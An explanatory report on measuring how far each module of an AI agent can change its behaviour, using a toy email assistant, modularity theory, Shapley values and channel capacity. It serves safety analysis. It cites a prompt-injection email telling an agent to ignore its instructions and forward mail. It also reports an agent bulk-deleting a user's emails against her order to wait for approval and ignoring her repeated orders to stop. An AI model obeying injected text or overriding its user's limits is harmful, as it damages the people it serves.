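# Mapping how far each module of an AI agent can influence what the agent does

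## What is a modular agent, and what would a map of influence show?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting on something outside itself, observing the result and choosing its next action accordingly. Most current agents combine a language model with other parts, such as a store of past information, a set of tools and some means of checking an action before it takes effect. A map of module influence would record how far each part can change what the agent does. A harmful action usually passes through several parts before it affects the outside world, so a developer who wants to prevent it needs to know which parts can start or stop it.

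A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that takes in text and produces text. By itself it can write an email but cannot send one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in code that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, processes the answer, calls any tools the answer names and feeds the results back to the model for another round. This loop is usually what distinguishes an agent from other systems, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not count a system without one as an agent.

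Sources agree on little else about what an agent is. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that there is no consensus on what defines one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that an agent work "with little to no human oversight", whereas the IMDA framework includes arrangements in which a person approves every action. The wider definition suits a study of influence better, because a human approver is another part that can allow or block an action.

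### Modules and interfaces

*Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines modularity as the extent to which a system decomposes into interacting modules "that can be understood separately". This standard is hard to meet for an agent that contains a language model, since nobody fully understands the model. Experiments need only a weaker definition, in which a module is a part of an agent that takes inputs, produces outputs and can be replaced or altered without changing the other parts. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, gives the engineering reason for building agents this way, which is that a developer can strengthen the checker without disturbing the planner.

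An interface is the channel through which one module's output reaches another, and the form that output must take. If an expenses tool accepts only a date, an amount and a vendor's name, a paragraph of free text will not get through, however plausible it is. An interface can therefore limit a module's influence before any other module judges the content.

The modules below recur in most descriptions of current agents.

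| Module | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Model core | Text that the harness assembles | Text, including proposals for action |
| Planner | A goal and the current situation | A series of steps, or just the next one |
| Memory | New observations, and queries about old ones | Stored facts and summaries of earlier steps |
| Checker (also verifier, critic or evaluator) | A proposed act or a finished result | Approval, rejection or a correction |
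| Executor | An act that has passed the checks | A command to a tool |
| Tools | A command with its details filled in | Information, or a change in the outside world |

Published lists of an agent's components differ slightly, so where to draw the boundaries is itself a question. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) includes the environment alongside the model, memory, tools and verifiers, and IMDA adds instructions, communication protocols and logging.

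The names in the table refer to jobs, and one program may do several of them. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) points out that in the common ReAct pattern, where a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, a single model selects the strategy, chooses each action, formats it and judges the result. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes an agent called Triad with a separate planner, actor and verifier, but all three are the same language model given different instructions. A diagram of Triad would show three boxes, but they may not be three independent sources of judgement.

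### One request, followed through the agent

Nowaczyk traces a case through an agent that looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of autonomous service vehicles. When one vehicle sends an over-temperature alert, a goal manager turns it into a diagnosis task. The planner, often a generative model, drafts the hypothesis that recent fast charging in hot weather may have unbalanced the battery cells. It also proposes that the agent fetch more detailed temperature data, simulate the battery under present conditions and, if the risk is too high, put the vehicle on reduced power and prompt the operator to plan a service stop.

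Next, a verifier checks the hypothesis against known kinds of failure and the proposed steps against policy. A tool router translates each step into an exact command. An execution gateway validates the command's parameters and runs the simulation in a sandbox, where mistakes have no outside effect. If the predicted risk exceeds the limit, a safety supervisor authorises the reversible reduction in power and raises a priority ticket. If any check fails, the supervisor halts the process, the vehicle receives no command and a human receives an explanation. Throughout, the memory holds working notes on the current case and records of older ones, while a log captures every step.

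The planner has by far the widest choice in this sequence, but it does not control the vehicle directly. The supervisor can do little more than authorise or halt, yet its decision determines whether the vehicle slows down. How much choice a module has may not match its power over the outcome, so its size or sophistication is a poor guide to its influence.

### Baseline and intervention

Any claim that a module changes the agent's behaviour needs a comparison between a baseline and an intervention. The baseline is the reference version of the modules. An intervention deliberately changes one module, or its output, and holds everything else fixed. Holding a module fixed means keeping its rule for responding to inputs the same, so its answers can still change. If a developer swaps the planner, for example, the checker will receive different requests and so give different answers.

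*The Verifier Tax* compares two versions of an agent that differ only in the verifier's instructions. In the first, Triad, the verifier has no explicit access to the policy of the domain in which the agent works. The second, Triad-Safety, adds the policy's procedural rules, such as authentication requirements, to the verifier's instructions. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) makes a smaller change, to a single instruction, to encourage the agent to stop and report difficulties. Mean scores rose on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze, but changed only slightly and in no consistent direction on a third, Terminal-Bench. The effect of even a one-sentence change can therefore depend on the task.

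Afoud and Wu compared five versions of an agent that shared one executor, one set of tools and one scoring program, and differed only in their verification parts. Each version used a small model and was tested on ten questions that required it to link four facts. The two versions without verification answered none, because every run hit a limit on steps or text. A version with verification and no planner answered eight and abstained on the other two. The sample is tiny, and Afoud and Wu treat the result as evidence about whether the agent stops properly, not about its accuracy at scale. Still, because the versions shared everything else, the verification parts are the natural explanation for the gap, an inference that a comparison of two unrelated agents could not support.

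### An email assistant with three modules

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to select and sequence actions "from a predefined tool set". An agent with only four actions in that set is small enough to examine completely.

Suppose an email assistant has a planner, a checker and an executor. The planner reads an incoming message and requests one of four acts, which are to archive the message, draft a reply without sending it, send a reply, or delete the message. The checker either approves the request or replaces it with "archive". The executor then carries out the resulting act.

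The interfaces are very narrow. The planner passes the checker one word from a list of four, so it cannot argue for its request or invent a fifth act, such as forwarding the message to a stranger. The checker cannot return the request for another try, whereas Triad's verifier sends back a critique and its actor may retry up to three times in a turn.

"Archive" is the fallback because it is easy to undo, though an urgent message in the archive may go unread. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine how severe an agent's errors can be, and contrasts a meeting, which the agent can reschedule, with an email to an outside party.

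Real assistants have memories and take many steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* puts short plans at 5 to 30 actions and long ones at 50 to more than 500, whereas the email assistant makes one decision about one message. The simpler example still has the feature that matters most for influence, which is that one module proposes an action and another can overrule it.

### What the map would contain

For each module, the map would list the behaviours the module can bring about, the conditions under which it can do so and the harm that could follow. The planner's entry would include deleting a message the user wanted, on condition that the checker approves the request. The checker's entry would include allowing or preventing a deletion, but not starting one. The executor belongs on the map even though it makes no choices when it works properly. A faulty executor with permission to delete could delete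 a message on receiving the word "archive", and no later module could intervene.

Parts of such a map already exist. IMDA's framework describes an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. The framework describes this range for the whole agent, and the map would break it down by module. The framework also lists typical failures by component. For example, a planner may misread what the user wants, or an agent may call the right tool with the wrong input. A map would add what the other components must be doing for each failure to affect the outside world.

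Studying the language model alone may not show how an agent built on it will act. Some safety tests put questions to a model and infer an agent's behaviour from the answers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the assumption behind this inference scaffold-generalization and considers it strong and unsubstantiated. A model inside an agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and the inference holds only if behaviour stays the same despite these differences. The paper describes its arguments and evidence as preliminary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, takes a similar position on practical grounds in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an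 exposed environment.

There is no standard method called "mapping module influence" and no agreed list of parts to map. Jia'an Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) divides agents into eight layers but explicitly presents them as a tool for analysis, not a formal standard. The methods come from several fields. Machine-learning researchers remove components and rerun benchmarks, and security researchers attack components to see what fails. Engineers inject known faults into hardware and software. Game theorists developed ways to divide credit among contributors, and neuroscientists and geneticists have long disabled one part of an organism to see what changes in the rest. Most measurements on AI agents concern task success or resistance to errors and attacks, so conclusions about safety need further argument.

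### Usual contribution, worst case and single incident

"What does this module do?" can mean at least three things, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A module's influence can mean what it contributes on average. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Liu calculated each component's Shapley value, which averages the change in score from adding that component to every possible combination of the others. On questions that required several documents, scored from 0 to 1, tool use added 0.177 on average and planning subtracted 0.029. Reflection added almost nothing on those questions, but added 0.065 on school mathematics. Adding reflection to an agent that already used tools lowered the score by 0.072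 with the small model and raised it by the same amount with a 70-billion-parameter model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all five components together scored about the same as tool use alone. "Planning" in this study was only an instruction to split the task into sub-goals, so the result doesn't establish how useful planners are in general. A module's average contribution depends on the tasks, the models and the other modules tested.

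The question can also be about the worst the module could do. In a month of ordinary messages, the email assistant's planner might never request a deletion. Its average contribution to lost mail would then be zero, but it could still have mail deleted whenever the checker would approve the request. Such cases are hard to foresee from ordinary use, because the input that triggers them may come from an attacker. Anthropic describes the standard example, an email in which an attacker tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward recent mail to a stranger. IMDA separates the two considerations by treating risk as a function of likelihood and impact, with separate factors for each.

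Finally, someone may want to know what the module did on one occasion. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails in bulk. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot that shows her telling the agent to stop several times within a few minutes while it keeps issuing commands. She had to run to the computer that hosted it. Yue said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens an agent's history to fit the model's limited input. By her account, the instruction was lost during compaction.

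That points to the memory module, but the evidence is thin. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, and it attributes the explanation to Yue. Another user suspected that the cause was leftover instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue replied she had removed all those she could find, might have missed some and had not yet worked that part out. Even a full explanation of that evening would not show how often compaction drops an instruction or how bad the worst result could be.

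One could also accept every detail of Yue's account and blame the lack of an outside check rather than memory. The rule about asking first existed only as text the model read, so it stopped having any effect once that text was gone. A checker like the one in the email assistant would have applied the rule from outside the conversation. IMDA likewise recommends enforcing human approval for OpenClaw through system-level controls where possible, because safeguards that exist only in the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten".

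## How can an agent be divided into modules?

A working agent consists of program files, written instructions and at least one trained network, and someone has to decide where one module ends and the next begins. That decision partly determines whether the OpenClaw incident began in the agent's memory or in the lack of a checker. This difficulty doesn't arise for the email assistant because its description already names three modules and the words that pass between them.

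People mainly divide an agent into modules by its software components, by the functions it needs (goals, a model of the world, planning and action), by the design decisions each part hides from the others, or by how densely its parts are connected. These methods often divide the same agent differently, so an entry in an influence map means little until the reader knows which division it assumes.

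### Software components and hidden decisions

A software component is a piece that a developer can start, stop or replace on its own, such as a database, a tool or the program that calls the language model. Components are easy to find, and an experimenter can record and alter the messages that pass between them. But one component may do several jobs, as in Triad, where a single language model plays all three roles.

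Software engineers had to decide how to divide programs into modules long before AI agents existed. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. One design makes each processing step in a flowchart a module. In the other, each module hides from the rest a design decision that programmers may want to change, such as how to store the lines. Parnas called this criterion information hiding. Other modules can get a particular character from the storage module, but they cannot depend on how it stores the text.

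Both designs work. The difference appears when programmers revise a decision.

| Decision that programmers revise | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a machine word | All | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them | Shifter, alphabetizer, output | Shifter |
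| Alphabetizing the whole list at once | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

Parnas points out that the two designs could still produce identical running programs. The boundaries between modules matter to the people who write and change the code, but someone who can only watch an agent at work may be unable to tell how its developers divided it.

Parnas's criterion also suggests what went wrong in the OpenClaw incident. How to shorten an agent's history is a storage decision, so its effects should have stayed inside the memory module. According to Yue, it instead affected whether the agent asked for permission.

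Hiding a module's internal details completely is difficult even in a small program. Parnas concluded in hindsight that the module for shifted lines still revealed too much, because its specification fixed the order of the lines. That ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start.

### Functions from separate systems

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) divide agents by function in *Decomposing Agency: Capabilities Without Desires*. They expect an agent to have goals, the ability to act, an understanding of its situation and the ability to plan. For example, someone who wants a cup of tea has a goal. Their hands and legs let them act, they understand their situation if they know where the kettle is, and they plan by working out that they should go downstairs and put it on. These functions may be hard to separate in a person, but different systems can also supply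 different functions.

Different people sometimes supply different parts of an agent. A person who consults a coach keeps the goal and the ability to act, describes the situation, and gets a plan from the coach. A management consultant supplies an understanding of the situation as well as the plan. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes supplies everything except the goal. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect AI to make such arrangements more common and to allow finer divisions. They use "scaffolding" to mean whatever connects the separate systems and determines the form in which information passes between them.

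This division does not match the email assistant's components one to one. The planner handles both understanding and planning, since it interprets the message and chooses an act. The user's goals lie partly in the planner's instructions and partly in the checker's rules about what to approve. Only the executor corresponds to a single function. A developer who wanted to change the assistant's goals would have to alter both the planner and the checker, and could easily miss one.

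Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's most important claim is that a system could provide useful plans without having goals of its own. They treat planning as a function that takes a goal and a description of a situation and returns an action. Similarly, people can work out how a burglar would enter their house and have no wish to burgle it. If a planner worked this way, its influence would depend on the goal someone gave it, and a developer could study the planner and the goal separately.

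Cotton-Barratt and Douglas are less sure that anyone can build one. Developers may find it hard to make a strong general planner without accidentally including goals, and users may worry that a developer included some deliberately. The functions also depend on one another, since a capable agent makes plans to find out more about its situation. A year later, one of the two wrote that the piece raised many more questions than it answered and was most helpful as a background model for avoiding confused assumptions. That seems fair. The account shows that separate systems can supply an agent's functions, but not that those functions are separate inside a given trained model.

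### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, offered a criterion that doesn't require knowing what the parts are for. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible, and those within each subsystem are much stronger.

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building is almost uniform in temperature.

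A table of numbers, or matrix, describes the heat flow. Its entry r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference in temperature. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε (epsilon). Simon concludes that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so that one thermometer per room is then enough to describe the building.

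If an agent were nearly decomposable, mapping influence would be much easier. An experimenter could study the planner alone over short periods and replace the rest of the agent with a few summary figures over longer ones. But commands, unlike heat, do not average out. The email assistant's planner sends the checker only one word per message, which is tiny compared with the computation inside a language model, yet that word can still cause the message to be deleted. Simon's coefficients measure effect rather than traffic, so this interaction would count as strong. A narrow interface therefore does not by itself make a system nearly decomposable.

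Simon loosened the definition to allow for parts that interact strongly with almost everything. His example was consumption in an economy, which has strong links to most sectors, even though most prices depend mainly on a few other prices. A memory that every module reads, or a language model that several modules share, may play a similar role in an agent.

Simon did not claim that every complex system divides this way. Systems that do not may "escape our observation and our understanding". If so, the systems people have studied would look more modular than systems in general.

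### Scoring a division with Q

A researcher with only a diagram of connections can look for groups of nodes that have many links among themselves and few to the rest. The standard score for such a division is modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. According to *Modularity and random graphs* (2025), it underlies the most popular algorithms for finding groups in real networks, including Louvain and Leiden.

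The score compares the links inside each group with the number one would expect by chance:

Q = Σ (e<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>²)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of all edges that have both ends in group i, and a<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of all edge ends that belong to group i. If the edges connected nodes at random, but each node kept its number of edges, the fraction of edges inside group i would be about a<sub>i</sub>². Q is the sum of e<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>² over all groups.

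Two triangles joined by one bridge edge have six nodes and seven edges in total. If each triangle is a group, each group has 3/7 of the edges inside it. The seven edges have fourteen ends, seven in each triangle, so a<sub>i</sub> is 1/2 and its square is 1/4. Hence Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14, or about 0.36. If one of the bridge's end nodes moves into the other group, Q falls to about 0.12. With all six nodes in one group, Q is 0. Of these three divisions, the one most people would choose by eye has the highest score.

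Q works less well on the email assistant, whose graph is three nodes in a line, with edges from planner to checker and from checker to executor. With everything in one group, Q is 0. Separating the executor gives 1/2 − 9/16 − 1/16 = −1/8, and making each module its own group gives −3/8. Q is therefore highest when the assistant is not divided at all, although a developer could replace any of its three parts. Q finds clusters of nodes, so it cannot find a module that the diagram shows as a single node.

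Another problem is that in large networks, the highest-scoring division can merge modules that are obviously separate. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) describes a ring of 24 tight groups, each of five nodes that all connect to one another, with a single edge between neighbouring groups. The obvious division into 24 modules scores 0.8674, but merging neighbours into 12 pairs scores 0.8712. Each merger puts a connecting edge inside a group, and in a network this large that gain outweighs the increase in the expected share. *Resolution limit in community detection* shows that the problem is general, and that one can construct any number of networks in which the highest-scoring division misses the obvious modules. An algorithm that maximizes Q could therefore combine a small checker with a neighbouring part, and the checker would not appear as a separate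 module on the map.

### Why dense connection need not match function

Even when maximizing Q gives the right clusters, they may not have separate functions, because Q counts edges without measuring the signals they carry. For example, two strong connections can carry signals that always cancel, and one sparse connection can carry the instruction that decides the outcome.

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested the relation directly. They built a neural network from two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each and varied the number of connections between them. Each half received a picture of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). To do this, each half needed to send the other only one bit of information, the parity of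 its own digit.

If p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist, Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the halves are unconnected. Béna and Goodman used three measures of how far each half specialized in its own digit. They retrained a small output layer to name each digit, searched for the connections that mattered most for each digit, and checked how closely each half's activity followed its own digit. At a Q of 0.35, almost the same as for the two triangles, they found little or no specialization. On two of the measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which meant keeping fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves. On the other measure, specialization rose earlier, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4.

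The network was small and its task was artificial, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to a language model. The result still shows that a clear cluster need not have a clear function. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) likewise found no precise match in language models between predefined cognitive functions and the communities of skills that the Louvain algorithm detected.

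### How training together blurs modules

The two halves of Béna and Goodman's network had separate inputs and needed to exchange little information, yet training mixed their functions once there were enough connections between them. This is a serious objection to dividing a trained agent by cognitive function. A developer may label three parts "goals", "world model" and "planner", but if they learn together, training adjusts each part to improve the joint result, whether or not its function still matches its label.

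Suppose a developer trains an email assistant as one network, with the goal of keeping the inbox small. The world model has to sort messages into categories, and an efficient category to learn is "clutter", which already contains a judgement about what the user wants. The planner learns habits that suit a small inbox, such as archiving long threads early. If the developer later replaces the goal with "never lose anything important", the categories and habits will still reflect the old goal. An experiment that changed only the goals module would therefore underestimate how much of the agent's behaviour came from its original goal.

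Developers can reduce the mixing by training parts separately or restricting what passes between them. Béna and Goodman's results suggest that the restriction may have to be severe. Parts trained separately may also perform worse than parts that learned together.

### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why we can't identify an agent's goals by ignoring the labels and looking for the division that describes the agent most simply. In the paper, an observer knows a person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. A split is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

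Any reward function passes this test, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three trivial splits:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
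- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function reversed

These are among the simplest splits, simpler than any a person would find reasonable. Every reasonable split also has an opposite of similar complexity, in which the agent wants the reverse and plans as badly as possible. For example, an assistant that archives newsletters might want them archived and be good at it, or it might want them kept and be consistently wrong about how to do that.

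The result depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined exactly, and it concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. A developer can also change the agent's parts. If rewriting the stated goal changes what the agent does, the planner that ignores its goal is ruled out. Other ambiguities remain. If one researcher says that the text in the goal slot expresses what the agent wants, and another says that it expresses the opposite and that the planner works in reverse, they will make the same prediction for every text put there. Choosing between them requires independent assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs.

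### Many divisions of one network

A single trained network can also be divided in many places. One can describe a network with three layers as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training process is the same either way. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), the modules that an algorithm found depended on how many the researchers requested. With ten modules, the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had one large group of neurons for programming. With twenty, that group split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every setting, so the divisions were not arbitrary, but no single number of modules was correct.

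The answer also depends on what counts as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on eleven tasks and looked for separate parts behind two of them. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two. In one type of network, assigning individual neurons to each task gave a separation score of 0.00. Saha and colleagues then allowed a part to be a pattern of activity across many neurons, and searched for such patterns by rotating the network's internal coordinates. The score for the same network rose to 0.37, and a more flexible transformation raised it to 0.47.

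### Good enough for the change at hand

The usual reply to these objections is that a developer needs only a division accurate enough for a particular change, not the one true division. Simon made a similar allowance with ε, since how many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on "how good an approximation we insist upon". Parnas's table also supports the reply, because the two designs handle a change of input format equally well but only one handles a change in storage well.

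The reply is useful only if one can tell when a division is good enough. Saha and colleagues' score comes from a test for this, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation. They removed the part they had assigned to one task and measured performance on both tasks, then did the same with the other part. A division passes if each removal damages the part's own task and spares the other. Damage to the other task lowers the score, which they measured on data they had not used to find the parts. Divisions into patterns passed where divisions into neurons failed, which is encouraging, although the two tasks had no computation in common and should have been easy to separate. The evidence is weaker for large vision and language models, because there they tested whether each part grouped similar images or sentences together, not how the model behaved when the part was removed.

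The same logic applies to whole agents. Suppose a developer changes the checker's rule so that the email assistant deletes only newsletters. Before running the assistant, the developer writes down that any other request to delete should now become "archive", and that every other act should stay the same, including the newsletter deletions that the checker already approved. If the planner stays fixed, the assistant will behave as predicted, because the new rule affects nothing else.

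A division that passes at first may not keep passing. A planner that learns from rejected requests might stop asking to delete unwanted mail and start sending unsubscribe requests instead. The checker would approve these, so a change meant only to prevent deletions would increase the number of emails sent. Like the independence of Simon's rooms, which lasts for hours but not days, the division would be good enough for the first day but not for the following month.

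The test also covers only the effects that someone thought to measure, on the inputs they tried. That is often enough for a developer who wants to improve average performance, but it is much weaker protection against an attacker, who will look for an interaction that nobody checked. So even if an agent's modules pass the test, its modular design may not make it safer.

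## What is a module's range of influence?

An attacker who takes over one module of an agent wants to know everything that module could make the agent do, and a developer who wants to stop the attacker needs the same list. That list is the module's range of influence. Writing it down exactly requires treating the agent's behaviour as a function of its modules:

b = f(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>, x)

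Here x is the situation, such as an incoming message and the state of the mailbox. Each m is one module's rule for turning its input into its output. The function f describes what happens when those rules run together, including the limits the interfaces impose. The behaviour b is whatever an observer decides to record, such as a single act or everything the agent does in a month.

Let M<sub>i</sub> be the set of versions of module i under consideration, including the baseline version. The range of influence of module i in situation x is then

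R<sub>i</sub>(x) = { f(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m′<sub>i</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>, x) : m′<sub>i</sub> in M<sub>i</sub> }

Module i's range of influence is the set of behaviours that result from trying each version of the module while the other modules stay at their baseline. Over several situations, the range contains every behaviour reachable in at least one of them.

A module's range always contains the baseline behaviour. If it contains nothing else, the module cannot change what the agent does, however complex its code is. *Real Computation or Merely Naming* (2026) looked for such modules among the 25 in one agent. Language-model agents read the code and reported whether each module's value reached any output. A value that was only logged or displayed did not count unless it could change behaviour.

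Control engineers call the same idea a "reachable set". *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a language model in conversation. The set contains every measured output, such as a level of formality, that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce from a given opening prompt after a given number of turns. A module's range is defined the same way, except that the module supplies the inputs instead of a user.

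### The email assistant's ranges

The email assistant is small enough that we can work out each module's range of influence by hand. Its planner requests one of four acts, its checker approves the request or replaces it with "archive", and its executor carries out the result. We assume for now that the executor works properly.

If the checker approves everything, the agent does whatever the planner requests, so the planner can reach all four acts. If the checker blocks deletion, requests to delete and to archive both end in archiving, so the planner's four possible requests lead to only three acts.

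The checker's range depends on the planner in the same way. When the planner requests archiving, the message is archived whether the checker approves or replaces the request, so the checker's range is one act. When the planner requests deletion, the range is two acts, because approval deletes the message and replacement archives it.

A module's range therefore depends on the agent it is part of, and a developer who moves a planner into an agent with a different checker has to work out the planner's range again.

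### Changing two modules at once

Suppose the baseline planner asks to archive a message and the baseline checker blocks deletion. Changing the planner alone can produce archiving, a draft or a sent reply. Changing the checker alone can produce only archiving. Neither change can cause a deletion, but together they can:

| | Checker blocks deletion | Checker approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Planner asks to archive | Archive | Archive |
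| Planner asks to delete | Archive | Delete |

Deletion is in the joint range of the planner and the checker, the set of behaviours reachable by changing both, but not in either module's own range. A map of single modules only would leave it out. This table shows that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole, and there is also a general theorem about such combinations.

Checking every combination soon becomes a lot of work. An agent with six modules has six single ranges but 57 joint ranges, one for each combination of two or more modules. A developer might reasonably start with the modules that one attack could change together. In Triad, where one language model plays every role, a message that misleads the planner may well mislead the verifier too.

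### Worst case and average

A list of acts doesn't show how much they matter. Suppose that, for a message the user needs, drafting a reply does no harm, archiving scores 1, sending a reply without permission scores 5, and deleting the message scores 10. If H is the harm score, the worst-case influence of module i is

W<sub>i</sub> = max H(f(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m′<sub>i</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>, x), x)

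where the maximum runs over all allowed versions of the module and all the situations under study. The planner's worst case is 10 if the checker approves everything and 5 if it blocks deletion.

The average effect of a replacement is the change it makes to the harm score, or to another outcome such as task success, averaged over a stated mix of situations:

A<sub>i</sub> = E[ H(f(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m′<sub>i</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>, x), x) − H(f(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>i</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>, x), x) ]

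The E stands for the average over situations. Shapley values go further and also average over which other modules are present.

An average can hide rare but serious harm. Suppose the baseline planner drafts a reply to every message and the checker approves everything. A clumsy replacement planner archives one message in 100, which raises the average harm by 0.01. A compromised one deletes one message in 10,000, which raises it by 0.001. On this measure the clumsy planner is ten times as harmful, although it never loses a message. A test on a few hundred messages would probably not catch the compromised planner deleting a message.

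Worst-case influence has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how likely the harm is. If the checker approves everything, any planner that could be replaced by a malicious one scores 10, however well the baseline planner works. The score helps a developer decide where to put a checker, but not which of two planners to choose.

### Channel capacity

Another way to measure a range is to ask how much an observer could learn about the module's output by watching the agent's behaviour. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication, measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If M is the module's output and B is the behaviour, the mutual information I(M; B) is the average number of bits that B reveals about M. It depends on how often the module produces each output. Channel capacity is the largest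 value that any choice of those frequencies can give:

C = max I(M; B)

When each output leads to one act with certainty, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable acts. The email assistant's figures for a message the user needs are as follows.

| Module that changes | State of the other module | Reachable acts | Capacity in bits | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Checker approves everything | Archive, draft, send, delete | 2 | 10 |
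| Planner | Checker blocks deletion | Archive, draft, send | 1.58 | 5 |
| Checker | Planner asks to archive | Archive | 0 | 1 |
| Checker | Planner asks to delete | Archive, delete | 1 | 10 |

When results are uncertain, capacity captures a loss of influence that the count of acts misses. If the checker approves half of all deletion requests at random, the planner can still reach four acts, but its capacity falls from 2 bits to about 1.70. It falls because an archived message no longer shows whether the planner asked to archive it or tried to delete it and failed.

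Measuring influence in bits ignores severity. The planner has three acts, or 1.58 bits, whether the checker blocks only drafts or only deletion, but the worst-case harm is 10 if deletion is allowed and 5 if it is blocked. Rare failures also barely change the measurement. If a checker that blocks deletion wrongly approves one request in a thousand, the planner's capacity rises by less than 0.0002 bits. That increase greatly understates how much the failure matters when an attacker can keep asking.

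*Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) gives an example from ordinary software in which counting outcomes and measuring their spread rank two inputs in opposite orders. A simplified landing alarm takes an aircraft's angle and speed and returns a risk from 0 to 3. A bad angle gives a risk of 3 at any speed. With a good angle, the risk is 0, 1 or 2, depending on speed. Changing the speed can therefore produce up to three outcomes (1.58 bits), and changing the angle can produce only two (1 bit), so speed has more influence by count. But the angle can move the risk by up to three levels and speed by at most two, so the angle has more influence by spread, and a pilot would probably worry about it more.

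An alternative is to measure how useful a range is for achieving goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) measures how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. In a simplified version for the email assistant, each act receives a random value between 0 and 1, and the planner picks the best one available. The best value averages 0.8 with four acts and 0.75 with three. The choice of goals can account for severity, but the result then depends on that choice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) raises this objection and adds that the measure mixes control with luck. The simplified version also mixes them, since a planner with only one act has no choice but still averages 0.5.

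### Empowerment

The use of channel capacity to measure an agent's influence goes back to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They wanted a single measure of advantage that would suit any organism. Sugar helps a bacterium and money helps a person, and more of either gives them more options. Counting possible actions would not be enough, because different actions can have the same result. For example, requests to archive and delete have the same result when the checker blocks deletion.

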